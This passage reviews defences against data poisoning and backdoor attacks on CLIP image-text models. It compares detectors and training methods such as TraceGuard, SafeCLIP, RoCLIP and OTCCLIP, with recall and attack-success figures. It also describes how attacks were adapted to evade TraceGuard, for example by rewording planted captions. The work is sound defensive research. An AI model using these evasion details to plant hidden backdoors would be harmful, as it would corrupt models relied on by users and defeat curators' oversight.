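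⟨g_i, g_j⟩ = ⟨h_i, h_j⟩ · ⟨δ_i, δ_j⟩

where g is the push, h is the input to the layer, and δ is the change in the layer's output that would reduce the training loss. Two pairs reinforce each other when the model represents them similarly and training moves their outputs in the same direction. If 300 random mismatches push in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about √300, or 17, times that of a single pair. If 300 planted pairs all push the same way, it is 300 times as strong. An attacker who hides by giving up coordination therefore loses most of the attack's strength.

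A curator may still be unable to find the planted pairs. The pushes occur inside a model that has not been trained yet, so the curator has to look for likely side effects in the data, such as a phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues treat the link between the pushes and these side effects as a prediction to test.

### From robust covariance to local density

SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh published in 2021, uses robust statistics to detect backdoors in ordinary image classifiers. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and collects its internal representations of the images in one class. Images that share a trigger tend to stretch these representations in a common direction, which spectral filtering looks for. SPECTRE estimates the covariance of the clean images with a method that planted images can hardly influence, then rescales the data so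 that clean images have the same spread in every direction, which makes the planted group stand out more.

Class labels make this much easier. Suppose 300 of 3 million images are planted, all labelled "banana", and 10,000 clean images share that label. The planted images are 0.01% of the dataset but 2.9% of the class. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions and a clean variance of 1, they would add about 15 to the variance within the class, compared with 0.05 in the whole dataset. Captions do not sort images into classes, so a curator of image-text data would have to group the images by concept first.

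Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use a signal that needs no labels. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data. If the model learns a trigger, it gives all images with that trigger similar embeddings, far from those of other images. They then draw random batches and measure the distance from each image to its 16th nearest neighbour. With a poison fraction of 0.01%, a planted image in a batch of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only planted image there (0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.90), in which case its neighbours are all clean and far away.

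Some subjects are rare, so a clean image can also be far from its neighbours. One of the scores that Huang and colleagues use, the simplified local outlier factor, allows for this:

score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o of q

where d is an image's distance to its own 16th nearest neighbour. If d is 0.9 for an image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. If it is 0.9 for all of them, the score is 1, and the image is not suspicious.

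This method works better when the poison fraction is low, unlike spectral filtering. When Huang and colleagues made planted images 10% of the data, a batch of 2,048 contained about 205 of them, and they were one another's nearest neighbours. The AUROC, here the probability that a planted image has a higher outlier score than a clean one, fell from almost 100% to 63%. Measuring the distance to the 256th neighbour instead restored it to 99.99%.

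When Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the training data with a patch backdoor, the filter detected the planted images with an AUROC of 99.86%. A cutoff that caught 95% of them removed only 0.25% of the clean images. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, the size they used, that would leave about 12 of 230 planted pairs and remove about 5,750 clean ones. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and a targeted attack on one photograph also stopped working. Of the nine attacks they tested this way, the filter was least effective against a mixture of three triggers, which still succeeded 15% of the time.

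Detection depended heavily on the image encoder. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the AUROC was at least 97% for every attack. With a transformer, it was only 71% for a backdoor that adds the patch to images whose captions already name the target. That attack is particularly relevant here because its captions are accurate, so a similarity filter has little to detect. But it succeeded only 19% of the time against the transformer, so the model may not have learned the trigger well enough for the images to stand out. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for detection, whichever model the curator finally trains. On a dataset of 12 million pairs, though, its AUROC for the attack with accurate captions was only about 90%.

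The detector also found what looks like an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions. Similar pictures of a birthday cake appear 798 times with the same caption, about 0.03% of the data. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger pattern from a model trained on this dataset. When they added the pattern to other pictures, the model matched 92% of them to the cake caption.

In a further test, detection improved slightly when the attacker knew about the detector. But this attacker could change the training objective, which someone who only plants data cannot do. The test therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who designs the planted images to spread out among clean ones.

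### Why another test found 7.4% recall

In Li and colleagues' comparison of 19 attacks, this detector's mean recall was only 7.4%. For the patch backdoor, it removed 4.8% of the planted pairs and 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

Differences between the attacks explain only part of this. Many of the 19 attacks do not target CLIP itself, and some plant so much data that a planted image's 16 nearest neighbours may all be planted too. But Li and colleagues tested the patch backdoor and the targeted attack, which Huang and colleagues had detected almost perfectly. The poison fraction cannot explain the patch result either, because it was about 0.5% in Li and colleagues' test, between the 0.1% and 1% at which Huang and colleagues had an AUROC of 100%.

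The encoder is a more likely cause, because the method needs a model that has learned the trigger. A public encoder that has never seen the planted pairs would embed a picture with a small patch much like the same picture without it, so detection would be close to chance. Li and colleagues do not say which encoder they used for this detector, so this explanation is a guess. The implementation's cutoff may also have been faulty, since it removed no pairs, clean or planted, for three attacks, including the targeted one.

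The 7.4% is therefore weak evidence against local density when the curator trains the encoder on the suspect data. That training took about 100 GPU-hours for 2.3 million pairs, while the scan afterwards took 15 minutes on four GPUs. The curator also cannot simply reuse the similarity filter's scoring model, because that model must not have learned the attacker's false association, which the local-density detector needs its encoder to have learned.

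### How TraceGuard works

TraceGuard avoids this training by using a public CLIP model. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar images and the ten most similar captions in the dataset, then computes six features.

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Similarity of the caption to the captions of the ten nearest images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Similarity of the image to the images of the ten nearest captions | Low |
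| Neighbour disagreement | Difference between the pairs reached through similar images and then similar captions, and those reached in the opposite order | High |
| Support gap | How much closer the neighbours are in one medium than in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | Largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase | High |

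Suppose an attacker plants 30 copies of a dog photograph with various captions about basketball. The ten images nearest to any copy are other copies, whose captions are also about basketball, so image-to-text support is high and looks normal. But searching by caption also finds genuine basketball pairs, whose images show players and courts, so text-to-image support is low.

The best feature varies between attacks. At a cutoff that removes 5% of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement catches 90% of the pairs planted by Shadowcast, and phrase frequency catches all those planted by Text-Guided Backdoor. No single feature catches more than 28% of the pairs planted by BadCLIP. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many place a pair in the top 10%.

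It uses these counts to choose how much data to remove. It takes the ranking whose top pairs most often rank highly in the others, and considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on, up to 70%. Among the shares p for which c is at least 1, it picks the one that maximises

p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count among the removed pairs minus the average among the rest. If c is 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.6 for the top 10%, the results are 0.075 and 0.06, so TraceGuard selects 5%.

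A refinement step can then replace the selected set. If many of the suspicious pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, TraceGuard can remove every pair containing that phrase. It can also cut off the set where a feature's values drop sharply. Against the MP-Nav attack, refinement raised recall from 5% to 100%, and the share of clean pairs removed fell from 20% to 4.4%.

Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the planted pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 cases, the attack success rate after training on the filtered data was at most 1%. Of the other six attacks, CorruptEncoder had hardly worked even without a filter. TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, which still had a 94% success rate, and TokenSwap, which had 39%.

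TraceGuard's benefit came from choosing the right pairs, not just from training on less data. After its filtering, the BadCLIP++ attack succeeded 4% of the time, about as often as when Li and colleagues removed every planted pair. When they removed the same number of pairs at random, the attack succeeded 89% of the time.

### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also adapted three attacks to evade TraceGuard. For Text-Guided Backdoor, they only had to spread the planted text over two alternative wordings. TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, hardly above the 9.9% of clean pairs it removed. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Rewording did not clearly weaken the attack. Without a filter, the reworded version succeeded 34% of the time and the original 26%, although the rates varied widely between training runs.

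The other two attacks, BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, were harder to hide, and recall stayed at 100% even with eight alternative wordings. When Li and colleagues also altered the images to fit in with their neighbours, recall for BadCLIP++ fell to 1% with four wordings, but the attack's success rate without a filter fell from 87% to 8%. The theory about coordination predicts this result. Li and colleagues caution that a better adaptation might evade the filter without losing so much effectiveness, as the reworded Text-Guided Backdoor did.

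TraceGuard also removes a lot of data from clean datasets. It discarded 5% to 10% of each of three single-source datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 6% of those from one part of COCO. Its rules always select some pairs for removal, so a curator cannot treat a removal as a sign of an attack.

The choice of public encoder matters even more. Li and colleagues kept TraceGuard's settings fixed and repeated the detection tests with four other encoders. Averaging their results over the 19 attacks gives:

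| Encoder | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% |
| CLIP RN50 | 67% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% |

For the attack that paired aeroplanes with captions about sheep, recall was over 99% with the default encoder and below 9% with each of the others. The features may well be useful with any encoder, but the fixed settings seem to suit the default much better than the others. A curator who uses a different encoder or a very different dataset would probably get lower recall than the headline 98.4%.

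### TraceGuard at one pair in ten thousand

None of the 19 attacks used a poison fraction as low as 0.01%, and TraceGuard's results at low fractions are inconsistent. In the 19-attack comparison, TraceGuard found every pair planted by BadCLIP++ at a fraction of about 0.3%. In another experiment, which varied the fraction, it found none of the poisoned pairs at any of the four nonzero fractions below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. Li and colleagues do not reconcile the two results.

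The surrounding data may explain some of the difference. When the training data contained both BadCLIP++ and a patch backdoor, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ pairs but only 5% of the patch pairs. With two more attacks added, it found at least 90% of the patch pairs and under 1% of the BadCLIP++ pairs. The total poison fraction was 0.6% in every mixture.

TraceGuard's rules suggest that it would have difficulty if only 0.01% of the training pairs were planted. Its smallest possible initial set is 1% of the data, so planted pairs could make up at most 1% of that set. Even if each had the maximum count of five, they would contribute at most 0.05 to the set's average count. Clean pairs would therefore almost entirely determine which ranking TraceGuard uses and how much it removes. The phrase-based refinement would probably not apply either, because a phrase found only in the planted captions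 would cover too little of the set.

Phrase frequency would be nearly useless as well. It records only the most common phrase in each caption, and a phrase that appears in 0.01% of captions would usually be rarer than some ordinary phrase in the same caption. The neighbour-based features are more promising, because a mismatched pair can disagree with its neighbours however rare it is. If the planted pairs had extreme values on one of these features, the refinement that looks for a sharp drop could still isolate them, but Li and colleagues' experiments do not show how often that would happen. For an attacker with 0.01% of the data, the evidence for local density is more direct, because Huang and colleagues tested their detector at that fraction.

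### Changing how the model trains

Other defences keep suspicious images and captions but stop the model from learning to associate them. In some passes through the data, RoCLIP (2023) pairs each image with the most similar caption in a random pool instead of its own. A photograph of a dog with a planted caption about basketball would then probably get a caption about dogs.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that RoCLIP stopped most attacks but lowered accuracy on ten image-recognition tests by an average of almost 10 percentage points. Part of that loss may come from shorter training. They trained RoCLIP for 24 passes through the data and the other models for 48, because longer training makes attacks on RoCLIP more likely to succeed.

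SafeCLIP uses a similarity filter during training. It first trains on images and captions separately for five passes, which moves pictures of dogs closer together and captions about basketball closer together. It then links images with text through one pass of ordinary CLIP training at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. After this, genuine pairs tend to score higher than planted ones, whose images and captions belong to different groups. SafeCLIP fits two bell curves to the scores and treats a pair as safe if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher-scoring curve.

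SafeCLIP trains in the ordinary way on pairs that qualify as safe, which at first were only 11% of a dataset of a million pairs. It continues to train on the remaining images and captions separately. After each pass, it scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

The gentle warm-up is essential. Increasing ordinary training at the low learning rate from one pass to two raised the share of planted pairs that entered the safe set from 0.09% to 6.8%. This shows how quickly a scoring model can learn an attacker's associations when a curator trains it on the poisoned pool.

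In Yang and colleagues' tests, SafeCLIP lowered the success rate of targeted attacks on Conceptual Captions from 94% to zero, kept accuracy about the same as ordinary CLIP's, and added about 30% to the training time. Planted pairs made up 0.05% to 0.15% of the data in most tests, and Yang and colleagues report that the warm-up could no longer separate most of them at 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues later tested both methods on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column gives ImageNet accuracy from the patch experiment. The poison fraction was 0.01% for the patch and for the target photograph, 0.07% for the patch with accurate captions, and 0.1% for the faint overlay, a nearly transparent cartoon image.

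| Defence | Patch | Patch, accurate captions | Faint overlay | One target photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 76% | 100% | 17.0% |
| RoCLIP | 0.1% | 0% | 51% | 100% | 12.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 20% | 54% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Local-density filter | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 16.2% |

The results for the target photograph are less decisive than they look, because they concern a single image and the success rate could only be 0% or 100%. Yang and colleagues found that both defences protected all 16 target photographs they tested on the same dataset. The failures against the overlay are more informative, because that backdoor's success rate is measured over the whole ImageNet test set.

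OTCCLIP also gives images new captions but compares them in more detail. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, divide each image into patches and each caption into words or word pieces. They then look for the cheapest way to match the two:

cost = minimum over T of Σ T_uv (1 − s_uv)

where s_uv is the similarity between patch u and word v, and T_uv is the share of the total match assigned to them. Suppose an image has two patches, one showing a dog and one showing grass. If the similarity is 0.8 between the dog and the word "dog" and 0.7 between the grass and "grass", the cost is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.25. A caption about basketball would cost more, so the image gets the caption about the dog. The full method adds a term that makes the minimum faster to compute.

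Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a million pairs. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time against RoCLIP, 6% against SafeCLIP and 0% against OTCCLIP. The poison fraction is unclear, because they give it as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. At 0.5%, SafeCLIP would be at the limit its designers had already reported.

OTCCLIP also had the best accuracy, averaging 13.1% over ten tests without further training, compared with 10.4% for undefended CLIP. But it adds training objectives that match image patches with words and also improve ordinary learning, so the gain does not show that re-pairing captions leaves accuracy unharmed. Li and colleagues did not include OTCCLIP in their comparison, so their work does not independently test its results. Zhang and colleagues warn that the extra computation could become a problem with very large datasets.

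### Repairing a trained model

CleanCLIP (2023) further trains a model that may already have a backdoor, using clean image-caption pairs. It combines the usual matching of images with captions and separate training on each, which is meant to weaken false links between them. The curator needs data known to be clean. According to Yang and colleagues, applying the same training to poisoned data can make an attack more successful.

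Li and colleagues tested CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against several attacks and compared each defended model with an undefended one. Each cell of the table lists the fall in attack success, then the change in accuracy or a similar measure of normal performance, both in percentage points.

| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 0 / −13 | 13 / −77 | 0 / +1 | 100 / +1 |
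| Aeroplanes and sheep | 21 / −59 | 20 / −75 | 15 / −9 | 20 / 0 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93 / −18 | 5 / −55 | 0 / +11 | −1 / −1 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85 / −5 | 64 / −25 | 4 / −1 | 88 / −2 |
| C² Attack | not tested | not tested | 92 / +4 | 93 / −5 |

CleanCLIP nearly matched TraceGuard against C² Attack but did little against most of the other attacks. RoCLIP stopped ToxicTextCLIP, which TraceGuard did not, but lowered accuracy by 18 points. RoCLIP may have succeeded partly because it replaces captions throughout the dataset, so it does not have to find every planted pair.

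SafeCLIP's large losses contradict its designers' results, possibly because Li and colleagues mostly used only 100,000 pairs for these tests. Yang and colleagues had found that the initial safe set shrinks from 18% of a dataset of 3 million pairs to 6% of one with 100,000, so the model would at first learn to match images with captions from only about 6,000 pairs. These losses are therefore a poor guide to those SafeCLIP would cause on web-scale data.

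### The cost of removing pairs

Removing suspicious pairs can have very little effect on accuracy. When Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of Conceptual Captions, ImageNet accuracy usually changed by less than one point. Some of the discarded images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions and useless for training.

A defence can cause a large loss in normal performance without removing any clean pairs. TraceGuard lowered normal performance by 19 points in the Shadowcast experiment. When Li and colleagues removed only the planted pairs it had detected and kept all the clean ones, performance still fell by about 20 points. The planted pairs had evidently been helping the model with its normal task as well as misleading it. That experiment used a small dataset to further train an existing model, where a hundred or so pairs can matter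 a great deal. If the planted pairs made up only 0.01% of a web pool, removing them should hardly affect performance.

Computing time could be a greater obstacle at that scale. On six high-end GPUs, TraceGuard took at least 79 minutes just to compute embeddings and initial scores for its largest dataset, about 592,000 pairs. This time grew roughly in proportion to dataset size, so DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs would take more than three years on the same hardware. A curator could cut this to about one year by first keeping only the top 30% of pairs by similarity score, or could share the work among more machines. But the first filter would remove many of the neighbours that TraceGuard relies on, and Li and colleagues tested the two filters only separately.
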